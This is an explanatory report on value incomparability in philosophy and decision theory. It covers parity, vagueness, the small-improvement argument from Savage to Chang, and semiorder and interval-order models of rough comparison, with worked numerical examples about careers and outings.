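# Parity, vague betterness and the small-improvement argument for value incomparability

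## Better, worse, equal, or none of these: the basic concepts

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things good and what makes some things better than others. When we compare two options, the first usually seems better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. Some pairs seem to fit none of these descriptions, and philosophers and economists have disagreed about why since the 1950s. The disagreement matters because, on many theories of rational choice, people should choose the best option or one of the best, which presupposes that the options form a ranking.

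Someone has a free Sunday afternoon and can either walk along the coast or visit a museum. She knows both places well, thinks it over, and cannot say that either would be better. Yet they don't seem exactly equal, since a free coffee at the museum would slightly improve that trip and still leave her undecided. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. What could she mean by saying that neither option is better and that they are not equal?

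Perhaps the question of which option is better deserves no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if it serves no practical function. She argues that the choice of what to do on a leisurely Sunday afternoon should leave room for whims and moods. Ruth Chang replied that this covers only a small range of choices, since a whim is a poor basis for choosing, for instance, between studying law and studying philosophy.

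### Better in what respect

A comparison relates two options and a covering consideration, which is the respect in which someone compares them, such as creativity or goodness as a career. A walk can be better than a museum visit as exercise and worse as a way to learn about painting. Speakers often leave the covering consideration to the context. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, calls it the "covering value" and argues that no comparison makes sense without one. One rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it cannot simply be greater, and she holds that "better" works the same way.

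A covering consideration can contain others. In Chang's example of a university filling a chair in philosophy, originality and clarity of thought contribute to philosophical talent. Talent, administrative skill and the ability to attract good graduate students in turn contribute to goodness as the new chair. Goodness as a Sunday outing also has parts. Hard comparisons typically arise when one option does better on some parts and the other does better on the rest.

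Some values, such as duty to others and one's own comfort, can seem too different for any single consideration to cover both. Chang tests for one with an extreme case. Suppose you can either save yourself a small inconvenience or save a stranger from severe physical and emotional trauma. Given both morality and prudence, saving the stranger is better overall. She argues that this judgement must rest on some consideration, even if the language has no name for it. The test does not always succeed. Nobody can sensibly say that, given literary and sartorial merit, *War and Peace* is better overall than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms. Chang concludes that a person who wonders whether a novel or a scarf is the intrinsically better birthday present has asked the wrong question, and should perhaps ask about the friend's tastes. Even when the test succeeds, it shows only that a covering consideration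 exists. As she says, whether that consideration ranks less extreme cases is a separate question.

### Incommensurable, incomparable, noncomparable

Some pairs are noncomparable, meaning that they fail to compare for the trivial reason that the covering consideration does not apply to them. The number four and the colour blue, for example, do not compare in respect of taste, because neither has a taste. The philosophers Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl point out that in such cases one may doubt even comparisons of a thing with itself, such as "The number five is at least as blue as itself." Noncomparability creates no practical difficulty because, as Chang remarks, no one ever has to choose between French toast and the city of Chicago for breakfast.

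The words "incommensurable" and "incomparable" cause more trouble, because authors use them differently. Chang's thesis and an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserve "incommensurable" for things that no common scale of units can measure precisely. This sense goes back to the Pythagoreans, who discovered lengths whose ratio can't be expressed in whole numbers. Things that are incommensurable in this sense may still be easy to rank. For example, oatmeal can be clearly better than cereal for breakfast even if nobody can say how much better. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats the two words as synonyms, meaning that neither thing is better and they are not equally good. Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) uses a third term, "trichotomous incomparability".

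This report uses the terms as the encyclopedia's current edition does, even when discussing authors who use them differently. Two things are **incommensurable** when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. They are **incomparable** when, in addition, no other positive value relation holds between them. Chang explains "positive" by comparing the world to a vast painting, where a positive claim states what colour a region is and a negative claim states only what colour it is not. "Better than" and "as cruel as" are positive relations, while "not better than" is negative. Many claims about incomparable options can still be true, including that both are better than some third option. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a pupil torn between joining the Free French Forces and staying at home with his mother. Chang notes that even if these options were incomparable, both may have been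 better than a life in a gambling hall.

The **trichotomy thesis** is the claim that better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations, so if two things can be compared, one of those three holds between them. If the thesis is true, every incommensurable pair is also incomparable. If it is false, some incommensurable pairs may be comparable. The best-known candidate for another such relation is **parity**. Two things are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

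### Rankings, ties and gaps

The formal side of the subject needs only one relation, "at least as good as", written A ≽ B. A is better than B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. A and B are tied, or equally good, when both hold. (Chang warns that in ordinary speech "at least as good as" might also stretch to things on a par. In the formal definitions it means better or equally good.)

A ranking is **transitive** when A ≽ B and B ≽ C guarantee A ≽ C. All three comparisons must use the same covering consideration. Chang describes someone who prefers skiing to hiking because it is more pleasant, hiking to a trip to the Bahamas because it is cheaper, and the Bahamas to skiing because they are more exotic. These preferences do not violate transitivity, although they seem circular, because each is based on a different consideration.

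A ranking is **complete** if, for every pair of options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both, if they tie). A **partial order** is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Mathematicians use that term only for rankings without ties and call a ranking that allows ties a preorder, but the difference matters little here.

A diagram of four outings shows what a partial order looks like. A boat trip to an island with both a coastal path and a museum is at the top. The coastal walk and the town museum are side by side below it, and an afternoon in a traffic jam is at the bottom. Lines run down from the boat trip to the walk and to the museum, and from each of these to the traffic jam. One outing is better than another exactly when you can follow lines down from the first to the second. The diagram therefore ranks five of the six pairs and leaves only the walk and the museum unranked.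 We could complete the order by putting the walk above the museum, putting the museum above the walk, or tying them, without changing the other rankings.

A **reward function** is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and developers train or build an AI system to make that number large. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a single reward function always gives a complete ranking of outcomes.

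In both a tie and an unranked pair, neither option is better, but the two behave differently when a third option is added. Call the plain walk W, the museum M, and the walk with an ice cream W+, and suppose that W+ is better than W. If W and M are tied, then W+ ≽ W and W ≽ M, so W+ ≽ M by transitivity. If M ≽ W+ also held, then W ≽ M and M ≽ W+ would give W ≽ W+, which contradicts the supposition that W+ is better than W. So W+ must be better than M. In general, anything better than one of two tied options is also better than the other.

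If W and M are unranked, the first step of this proof fails because W ≽ M does not hold. W+ may then be better than W and still be unranked against M. This means that being unranked, unlike being tied, is not transitive. If W ties with M and M ties with W+, then W ties with W+.

The difference is harder to see in what people do. Danan's *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* explains that if a person's preferences are complete, an observer can infer them almost directly from her choices, since she weakly prefers x to y if and only if she selects x when offered the two. If her preferences leave x and y unranked, she still selects one when she has to, but her selection no longer reveals a preference.

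Economists have at least found ways to detect ties. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, had 138 laboratory subjects choose from 50 menus of gift cards, ticking any number of items on each. One randomly drawn menu determined the payment. Subjects who had ticked everything on it received an item at random and their full cash endowment. Subjects who had ticked only some items made a final pick, and lost part of the cash if they now wanted something they had not ticked. A person for whom all the items tie therefore loses nothing by ticking everything, but a person with a favourite risks ending up with something worse. The choices of 100 subjects came close to those of a consistent maximiser, and 83% of these 100 had at least one tie in their recovered preferences. This is good evidence that ties are common, but weaker evidence about unranked pairs, because the design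 assumes that each subject's ranking is complete, and somebody who could not rank two items might tick both too.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that choices can sometimes reveal gaps in preferences as well. They relax a standard axiom about how choices from different menus must be consistent, and show that an observer may then be able to distinguish an indifferent chooser from an indecisive one.

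### Vagueness

A comparison using "better" may have no answer because there is a gap in the ranking or because "better" is vague. A word is vague when it has borderline cases, and the stock example is "bald". Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, describes Picasso as clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo as clearly not. Some men in between are hard to classify, and counting their hairs does not help, because nothing in the use of the word fixes an exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes such absolute borderline cases, which no possible method of inquiry could settle, from cases that a better test would settle. For example, a boy may look borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index.

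Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap", *soros*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. In one version, the first premise is that a man with one hair is bald. The second is that if a man with some number of hairs is bald, so is a man with one more. Applying the second premise repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a man with 100,000 hairs is bald. That conclusion is false, the first premise is true and the reasoning looks valid, so the second premise seems to be false. But in classical logic, denying the second premise means accepting that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

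A **precisification** is one admissible way of making a vague word exact. One precisification of "bald" might be "having fewer than 5,000 hairs", and another "having fewer than 5,001". An admissible precisification must respect the clear cases, so every precisification of "bald" must count Picasso as bald.

**Supervaluationism** is the view that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every precisification (way of making it precise), false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. If Harry is a borderline case, "Harry is bald" is indeterminate, but "Harry is bald or he is not" is true because it holds wherever one draws the line. "Some number of hairs is the last that counts as bald" is true for the same reason, although no sentence naming a particular number as the last is true. Critics find this odd. Supervaluationists reply that there would be a sharp boundary only if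 it were true of a particular number that it is the last.

**Epistemicism** is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. On this view, one hair can make the difference between bald and not bald, so the second premise of the sorites is false. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender, holds that the boundary depends on the whole pattern of speakers' use of the word, which nobody can survey. The theory keeps classical logic, though even its proponents grant that it is hard to believe.

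Comparative words can also be vague. If two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, it may be indeterminate which is redder. "Better as a Sunday outing" is plausibly vague in the same way. On one precisification, exercise has more weight and the walk is better, while on another, learning has more weight and the museum is better. If the two outings are incommensurable as defined above, it is false that the walk is better, false that the museum is better and false that they are equally good. If the comparison is instead indeterminate, at least two of these claims are neither true nor false.

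### Four explanations

The woman with the free Sunday might be right in several ways, or she might be mistaken. The outings may be incomparable, with no positive relation between them as outings. They may be on a par, as Chang would suggest for many such pairs. "Better" may be vague, so that it is indeterminate which of the three familiar relations holds. Or one of the three may hold, and she does not know which and perhaps cannot. Different cases may call for different explanations, and Raz thought both incomparability and indeterminacy possible. For epistemicists, an appeal to vagueness is also an appeal to ignorance, because they think borderline cases have answers that nobody can find out.

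## The small-improvement argument, 1954 to 1986

The reasoning about the free coffee began as an argument about preferences. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage briefly raised the idea of slightly improving one of two options between which a person seems indifferent. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces a long philosophical literature back to this remark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 and credited it to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

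Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, so anyone who prefers neither of two options must be indifferent between them. Adding a small bonus to either option tests this. Someone who is indifferent should then prefer the option with the bonus. If they still have no preference, the theorist has to explain why.

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa turned this into an argument in his 1974 paper "The Good and the True". He describes a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, then raises the sum to $1,500. If she was indifferent at $1,000, the axioms of preference require her to prefer $1,500 to her virtue exactly as much as she prefers it to $1,000, but she does not prefer it to her virtue at all. A theorist who insists that she is indifferent must hold that her virtue equals both $1,000 and $1,500, although she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. De Sousa preferred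 to call the options incomparable. Raleigh quotes the passage in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* and doubts that philosophers have done enough to justify the step to incomparability.

### From preferences to value

De Sousa's case concerns one woman's attitudes, and a critic could reply that she is confused or has not made up her mind. In the 1980s several philosophers made the same argument about which option is better. If that argument works, even someone who makes no mistake will find that neither option is better and that the two are not equal.

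In Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. Of the First Poet and the Novelist, neither is the worse writer, while the Second Poet has a slight edge over the First. If the First Poet and the Novelist were exactly equal, the Second Poet would have to be better than the Novelist, but Parfit denied that the Second Poet must be better. He called the First Poet and the Novelist "roughly equal", by which he did not mean that the difference between them is small or that it matters little who wins.

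In 1985, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied a version of the argument to the strength of moral requirements. For instance, a duty to keep a promise might be neither stronger nor weaker than a duty to prevent some pain, and this might still be true if the promise were slightly more solemn.

Joseph Raz gave the best-known example in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly more successful legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Raz generalised this by counting two options as incomparable if neither is better and some third option could be better than one of them without being better than the other. The philosopher Martijn Boot notes that Raz called this phenomenon the "failure of transitivity". The phrase can mislead,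 because the relation that fails to be transitive is "neither better nor worse than", and "better than" may still be transitive in Raz's case.

### The premises and the proof

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, stated the argument in a form that covers all these examples. A+ is a slightly improved version of A, and the covering consideration stays the same throughout.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
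2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

Premise 1 already rules out A being better or worse than B, so the proof only has to rule out equality. Suppose A and B are equally good. A+ is better than A, so it is also better than B, by the same transitivity proof as for the walk with an ice cream. This contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good.

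The proof doesn't need full transitivity. Van Hees and colleagues prove that the argument is valid if and only if, among these three options, anything better than one of two tied options is also better than the other. Some versions don't state this condition. Messerli and Reuter, for example, claim to use only first-order logic. They suppose that A and B are equal, replace B with A in premise 3, and get "A+ is not better than A", which contradicts premise 2. Raleigh replies that logic lets us swap two names for the same thing, but not two things that are merely equally good. Assuming that equally good things can replace each other in every comparison means assuming the condition that van Hees and colleagues identified.

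The argument also works when the small change is for the worse. If a slightly worse legal career is still not worse than the musical one, a mirror-image proof shows that the original careers are not equal. The change can also be neutral. Van Hees and colleagues imagine a music lover who has no strict preference between a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She likes Dylan's first and second Amsterdam concerts equally, but she prefers the second to the opera because of one song that he sang only that night. If she were indifferent between the first concert and the opera, she would also have to be indifferent between the second concert and the opera.

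A weaker assumption, taken from the economist Kotaro Suzumura, is still enough to show that two of the three options are unranked, though not which two. The assumption is that a chain of "at least as good as" steps never leads from an option to something strictly better than it. Suppose that law ties with music. If music were at least as good as the improved legal career, the chain would run from law to music to improved law, which is strictly better than law. So music is not at least as good as improved law. Since improved law is not better than music either, by premise 3, those two careers are unranked.

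### Two careers in numbers

A numerical example helps show how the premises fit together. Suppose each career is scored from 0 to 10 on income and on fulfilment, with law as A = (8, 4) and music as B = (4, 8). Let *w* be the weight on income and 1 − *w* the weight on fulfilment, so law scores 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and music scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*). Suppose all we can say about *w* is that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The improved legal career, A+, is (8.5, 4).

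| Weight on income | A (law) | B (music) | A+ | A minus B | A+ minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 | +0.8 | +1.1 |

Suppose one career is at least as good as another when it scores at least as high at every weight in the range. Law (A) and music (B) are then unranked, since each scores higher at some weights. A+ is better than A, because it scores higher at every weight. But A+ is not better than B, because B still scores higher when *w* is 0.4. All three premises are true, and so is the conclusion.

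The extra half point of income is small compared with the spread of weights. Income has to rise by 2 points, to 10, before law is at least as good as music at every weight. At that income the two careers tie when *w* is 0.4, and law is better at every other weight. If the range ran only from 0.49 to 0.51, a rise of about 0.17 would be enough, so A+ would be better than music.

This shows that the premises are consistent with each other and with a transitive ranking. It doesn't show that real careers are like this, because the scores and the range are stipulated. The range could also mean several things. Perhaps reasonable people may choose any weight in it, perhaps "good career" is too vague to fix one weight, or perhaps no exact weight exists. Or one weight may be correct but unknown. In that case the argument fails, because every weight makes one of the premises false. If the correct weight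 is below 0.5, music is better, and if it is above 0.5, law is better, so premise 1 is false either way. If it is exactly 0.5, the careers tie, but A+ then beats music by 6.25 to 6, so premise 3 is false.

### Are the premises true?

Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner questioned premise 2, which looks the safest. They suggested that adding $1,000 to a lawyer's salary makes hers a better legal career but not a better career, so the covering consideration changes partway through the argument. Chang answers by comparing the options as legal careers from the start. She takes a post in public interest law and one in corporate law, neither of which seems the better legal career. Another $1,000 makes the public interest post a better legal career than it was, but it still need not be better than the corporate one.

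Premises 1 and 3 depend on judgements about hard cases, and some critics think that people in such cases don't know which option is better. Chang therefore looks for a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. In her example, you taste a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup, but not better than the coffee. You are better placed than anyone else to know which drink tastes better to you. Jeff McMahan pointed out that the taste of the coffee may have faded by the time you drink the tea, as he had found with whiskies. So Chang offers two dresses side by side, one blue and one red, which you can compare at a glance. These cases support the premises best, but they concern a person's own tastes, so somebody could accept them and still doubt the argument when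 it is applied to careers.

Chang also gives an abstract version, which does not depend on a verdict about any particular pair. It relies on a general claim that even someone who knows nothing about paintings could accept. For some pairs of very different things, a tiny change, such as one more dollar of salary, cannot turn the worse of the two into the better. Suppose a legal career pays so badly that it is worse than the musical one, and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better. No single dollar takes it from worse to better, so at some salary it must be neither. It cannot be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar raise would then turn the worse career into the better one, which the general claim rules out.

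The two-careers example behaves this way. Law is worse than music at incomes up to about 6.7 and better from 10 upwards, with a gap in between. A dollar might move law out of the gap at either end, but not across it. But the claim about the dollar resembles the sorites premise that one more hair never makes a bald man stop being bald. Chang denies that her argument is a sorites, but critics who attribute hard cases to vagueness disagree. They also suspect that premises 1 and 3 are sometimes neither true nor false.

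In 2010 Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza published an objection that does not depend on ignorance or vagueness. As Gustafsson's thesis, *Essays on value, preference and freedom*, summarises it, there may be reasons to believe each premise, but these reasons conflict, so they do not add up to a reason to believe all the premises together. For example, suppose someone accepts premise 1 only because the advantages of the two careers seem to balance exactly. She should then expect a little extra salary to tip the balance, so her reason for accepting premise 1 is also a reason to reject premise 3.

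The arithmetic above does not answer this objection, since premises that could all be true may still not be jointly justified. Erik Carlson replied in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) that modifying one of the two main premises removes the conflict. Also, if someone accepts premise 1 because income and fulfilment have no exact rate of exchange, the same reason supports premise 3, so her reasons for the two premises do not conflict. The objection therefore seems strongest against people who rely only on an impression that the options are evenly matched.

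### Giving up transitivity instead

Raleigh objects to how philosophers use the argument, even if all three premises are true. The premises conflict with transitivity and completeness taken together, so someone who accepts them could keep completeness and give up transitivity. Neither A nor B is better (premise 1), so if the ranking is complete, they tie. Since A+ is better than A (premise 2), transitivity would then require A+ to be better than B, but premise 3 denies this. The theorist who insisted that de Sousa's woman was indifferent keeps completeness in this way.

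The position is not absurd. Van Hees and colleagues point out that a ranking can satisfy the premises and be complete without containing any cycle of strict preference. If B ties with both A and A+, someone choosing among the three can still pick a best option, either A+ or B. Raleigh cites an empirical study by Messerli and Reuter, which suggests that a significant majority of people violate transitivity in hard cases. He also notes that the familiar argument against intransitive preferences, that people who have them would pay again and again to trade in a circle, itself assumes completeness, so a defender of transitivity cannot simply appeal to it.

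Raleigh concludes that the small-improvement argument is a red herring, because it persuades only people who already trust transitivity more than completeness. He is right about the logic, but many people do trust transitivity more. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and Raleigh's weak intuition is that transitivity is closer to the ordinary idea of a rational choice. Applied to value, the reversed argument also has the odd result that law and music are equally good, yet a better legal career is no better than music.

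### Huge improvements

When a small improvement fails to settle a comparison, the reason may be that the options are close and the comparison is rough. That explanation is less plausible when a large improvement fails. In 2021 Chrisoula Andreou examined arguments that replace the small improvement with a huge one. The two-careers example can't support such an argument, because 2 extra points of income are enough to put law ahead. No rise in income would put law ahead only if the range of weights on income went down to 0, where income counts for nothing and law trails by 4 points however much it pays.

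Andreou thinks that there is a way around the huge-improvement argument too, but that looking for it teaches us something about the options. She suggests that if any options are incomparable, the interesting feature lies within at least one of them, which combines something good with something bad and is not good, bad or even fairly neutral overall. An example might be a job that fulfils a lifelong ambition but takes someone away from a dying parent. Raz's two careers are different, because each is clearly a good life. Someone could still insist that the job is comparable with other options, but Andreou argues that being comparable would then require very little.

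### Incommensurable, but perhaps still comparable

If the premises are true and transitivity holds, the argument proves that A and B are incommensurable. Proving that they are incomparable also requires the trichotomy thesis. Raz drew this stronger conclusion, but Parfit did not, and neither did James Griffin, who also wrote of "rough equality" in *Well-Being* (1986).

Chang explains the missing step by imagining people who recognise only two relations, "better" and "worse". When they meet two equally good things, they find that neither is better and wrongly declare the pair incomparable, because they have overlooked equality. A philosopher who infers "incomparable" from "not better, not worse and not equal" may be making the same kind of mistake, if there is a fourth relation that has been overlooked.

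The analogy does not show that a fourth relation exists. One could define "comparable" to mean that one of the three relations holds, and the stronger conclusion would then follow trivially. But Chang replies that the dispute over whether there are two relations or three is clearly not about a definition, so the dispute about a fourth need not be either. Boot sides with Raz and argues that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability. He adds that even if parity were possible, it would make no difference to practical reason, because reason would still leave the choice between law and music open.

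## Semiorders, interval orders and fuzzy preference as models of rough comparison, from 1956

Two years before Duncan Luce presented his version of the small-improvement argument, he published a theory of preference in which all three of the argument's premises can be true. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce 1956) begins with the standard economic assumption that indifference is transitive, which lets economists sort options into groups whose members all tie and draw each group as an indifference curve. But people can't detect every difference in how much they like things, and the economist W. E. Armstrong had already argued that indifference is not always transitive.

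In Luce's counterexample to the transitivity of indifference, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is offered 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. She cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which has five cubes, but she prefers the first. It would be odd to call her irrational, since her indifference is intransitive only because she cannot taste such small differences.

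### A score and a threshold

Luce kept transitivity for preference and gave it up for indifference. In his model every option has a score, and one option is better than another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Write x ≻ y for "x is better than y", write u for the score, and let the threshold be 1. Then:

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + 1.

A **semiorder** ranks one option above another just when its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Semiorders can represent the small-improvement case. Suppose the threshold is 1, and a legal career (A) scores 0, a musical career (B) 0.8 and an improved legal career (A+) 1.5. Neither law nor music is better than the other, because their scores differ by only 0.8. Improved law is better than law, because it scores 1.5 more, but not better than music, because it scores only 0.7 more.

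The model leaves open whether law and music tie. Someone who gives up transitivity to keep completeness, as Raleigh allows, can call all pairs within the threshold ties, while someone who insists that "at least as good as" is transitive has to call them unranked. Both agree about which options are better than which.

A semiorder applies the same threshold to every comparison, which suits cups of coffee better than careers. A person can easily tell that a legal career is better with a higher salary, even though her comparison of law with music is very rough. A semiorder cannot represent both judgments if the salary rises twice. In the two-careers example, where the weight on income lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the legal income might rise from 8 to 8.5 and then to 9. Each legal career is better than the one before. The first is not worse than music, and the last is not better than music,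 since it scores 6.0 against 6.4 when the weight on income is 0.4. In a semiorder, each legal career would have to be more than 1 above the one before, so the first and last would be more than 2 apart and music could not be within 1 of both.

### Intervals of unequal length

The natural repair is to let some options be rougher than others. Each option x gets an interval of scores, with a lower end l(x) and an upper end h(x), and one option is better than another only if its whole interval is higher:

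x ≻ y if and only if l(x) > h(y).

A ranking that some set of intervals produces in this way is an **interval order**. A semiorder is the special case in which all the intervals have the same length. In an interval order, the three legal careers can have the single scores 1, 2 and 3, while music has the interval from 0 to 4. Each raise then makes law better, but music is unranked against all three legal careers.

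The mathematician Peter Fishburn studied interval orders in *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals* (1970). Bosi et al. (2014), in *Continuous representability of interval orders*, note that researchers usually credit interval orders to Fishburn and semiorders to Luce, but that Norbert Wiener had already introduced both under other names, at least implicitly.

Both kinds of order have axioms that mention only "better than":

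- Irreflexivity: nothing is better than itself. In symbols, x ≻ x never holds.
- The interval condition: if a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
- The semiorder condition: if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then for every d, a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

Interval orders satisfy the first two axioms, and semiorders satisfy all three. Transitivity follows from the first two axioms. If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, the interval condition gives either a ≻ c or b ≻ b, and irreflexivity rules out b ≻ b. If a, b and c are the three legal careers and d is music, the double raise violates the semiorder condition.

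In a complete ranking with transitive ties, if x ≻ y, then every third option z is either worse than x or better than y. Van Rooij (2009) calls this stronger condition being "almost connected". A single small improvement violates it, because improved law is better than law, but music is neither worse than improved law nor better than law.

The interval can stand for different things. Luce's threshold represents a limit on what a person can detect. Parfit, whose two poets and novelist were "roughly equal", came to think that value itself can be imprecise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 2016 that this imprecision does not come from vague concepts and would remain even if we knew all the facts. An interval is not an adequate model of imprecise value, despite its appeal, because it fails when both options improve.

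### Improving both options

Suppose you can travel to Australia or to South Africa, and neither trip is better. A $100 bonus makes either trip better than it was, but not better than the other trip without a bonus. The small-improvement argument needs only one of these bonuses, but with both, no assignment of intervals to the four options fits these comparisons.

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, gives a short proof. Let A and B be the trips, and A+ and B+ the same trips with a bonus. Since A+ is better than A, the lower end of A+ is above the upper end of A, and likewise for B+ and B. The proof then considers whether A or B has the higher upper end.

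1. If A's upper end is at least as high as B's, then the lower end of A+ is above the upper end of B too, so A+ is better than B.
2. If B's upper end is at least as high as A's, then the lower end of B+ is above the upper end of A too, so B+ is better than A.

One of the two must hold, so at least one bonus settles the choice. This is the interval condition again. Rabinowicz credits this point to the philosopher Sven Danielsson, who taught it to him in the 1970s and published it in 1983 in a paper on how one cannot measure well-being.

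The two-careers example has the forbidden pattern. Let the improved musical career be B+ = (4, 8.5). It beats B = (4, 8) at every weight, just as A+ = (8.5, 4) beats A = (8, 4). But B+ is not better than A, because when the weight on income is 0.6, B+ scores 5.8 and A scores 6.4. As before, A+ is not better than B either. The example is a consistent partial order, so the problem is with using intervals to represent it.

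Across the whole range of weights, A scores between 5.6 and 6.4, and A+ scores between 5.8 and 6.7. These intervals overlap, although A+ scores higher than A at every weight. A can score higher than A+ only if we use different weights for the two, which nobody would do when comparing two salaries in the same profession. Separate intervals give the range of each option's score but leave out the fact that the two scores rise and fall together.

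A defender of intervals could still deny the judgements and say that one of the two bonuses must make its trip better than the other. They would then have to say which bonus does so, and nothing in the example favours either trip.

### Gert's intervals and Chang's reply

In 2004 the philosopher Joshua Gert used intervals to explain parity. He holds that one thing is better than another when not preferring it would be irrational. But people may often rationally differ, and one person may rationally want the same thing more or less strongly. Gert therefore gave each item an interval of permissible strengths of preference. Under his Range Rule, x is better than y if and only if the weakest permissible preference for x is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for y.

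Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, illustrates the rule with numbers. If x's interval runs from 10 to 40 and y's from 5 to 30, you may want x at strength 30 and y at 10, or x at 10 and y at 30, so you may prefer either. If y's interval runs only from 5 to 9, x is better.

In his own example, Gert compares the itch of poison ivy with the pain of having a tooth filled. A day of itching is better than a week of it, but neither seems better or worse than the filling. Intervals of 5 to 7 for the day, 2 to 4 for the week and 3 to 6 for the filling fit these judgments. Adding a slightly shorter dental treatment, which is better than the filling but not better than the week of itching, brings back the pattern that no intervals can fit.

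Rabinowicz also objects that equality almost never occurs in this model, because two different things can be equally good only if each has a single permissible strength of preference and the two strengths are the same. The model has trouble with incomparability too. Rabinowicz counts two things as incomparable if it is impermissible to prefer either or to be indifferent between them. But if both have permissible strengths, some preference or indifference between them is permissible. For two things to be incomparable, at least one would need an empty interval of permissible strengths, and it would then be incomparable with everything.

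Chang replied to Gert in 2005 and argued, with a formal proof, that interval values leave no room for parity. The proof with the two trips does not mention parity. Its premises are two judgements that one option is better than another and two that one is not, so philosophers who think the trips incomparable can accept it as readily as Chang can. Rabinowicz says her arguments are partly similar to his. One of her objections uses a different premise, that everything is exactly as good as itself. If you may want a painting at strength 10 and may also want it at strength 40, the model seems to let you prefer the painting to itself. Rabinowicz thinks this is a misunderstanding, because nobody can want one thing at two strengths at the same time.

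His reply is right, but it relies on a limit on which strengths a person may combine, and the model sets no such limit across different items. If the strengths must match for one trip, they should at least nearly match for two trips that differ only by a $100 bonus. Chang's complaint therefore points to the same defect as the proof, even if it fails as she stated it.

### A weaker rule for intervals

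A defender of intervals might let them overlap and adopt a weaker rule, on which x is better than y when both ends of x's interval are higher than the corresponding ends of y's. If Australia's interval runs from 1 to 8, or from 2 to 9 with a $100 bonus, and South Africa's runs from 4 to 5, or from 5 to 6 with the bonus, then each bonus improves its own trip but leaves the two trips unranked against each other. But this rule breaks the link with rational preference, because the model permits you to want Australia at strength 8 and Australia with the bonus at strength 2, and so to prefer the worse option.

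The weaker rule also fails when comparisons involve three respects. Rabinowicz gives an example that he owes to Erik Carlson and to Fishburn's work on interval orders. It can be applied to jobs that differ slightly in pay, interest and free time. Three jobs are each higher in two respects (pay and interest, pay and free time, or interest and free time), and three others are each higher in only one. The job that is higher in pay and interest is better than the job that is higher only in pay and the job that is higher only in interest. But it is not better than the job that is higher only in free time, because nobody can say whether the extra time makes up for the rest.

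No intervals fit these six jobs. If the pay-and-interest job is not better than the free-time job, then the free-time job must be at least as high at the lower or upper end of its interval. The same goes for the other two pairs of this kind. With three pairs and only two ends, two pairs must share an end. Suppose that, at the lower end, the free-time job is at least as high as the pay-and-interest job, and the interest job is at least as high as the pay-and-free-time job. The pay-and-interest job is better than the interest job, so its lower end is higher. Likewise, the lower end of the pay-and-free-time job is higher than that of the free-time job. The lower end of the pay-and-interest job would then have to be higher than itself, which is impossible. Any other choice of two pairs leads to a similar contradiction. Rabinowicz adds, and says that Chang notes this too, that the example is also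 a counterexample to a rule under which the intervals may tie at one end.

The objection also applies to probability. Gert modelled his intervals on imprecise probabilities, where a person gives a proposition a range of probabilities instead of one number. Take two unrelated propositions that you can't rank, such as that it will snow in Oslo next Christmas and that a certain bill will pass. Each is slightly more probable than its conjunction with "the next throw of this die will not be a six". Yet it may be that neither is more probable than the other's conjunction with that claim about the die. This is the same pattern as with the two trips, and Rabinowicz concludes that intervals cannot represent "more probable than" either.

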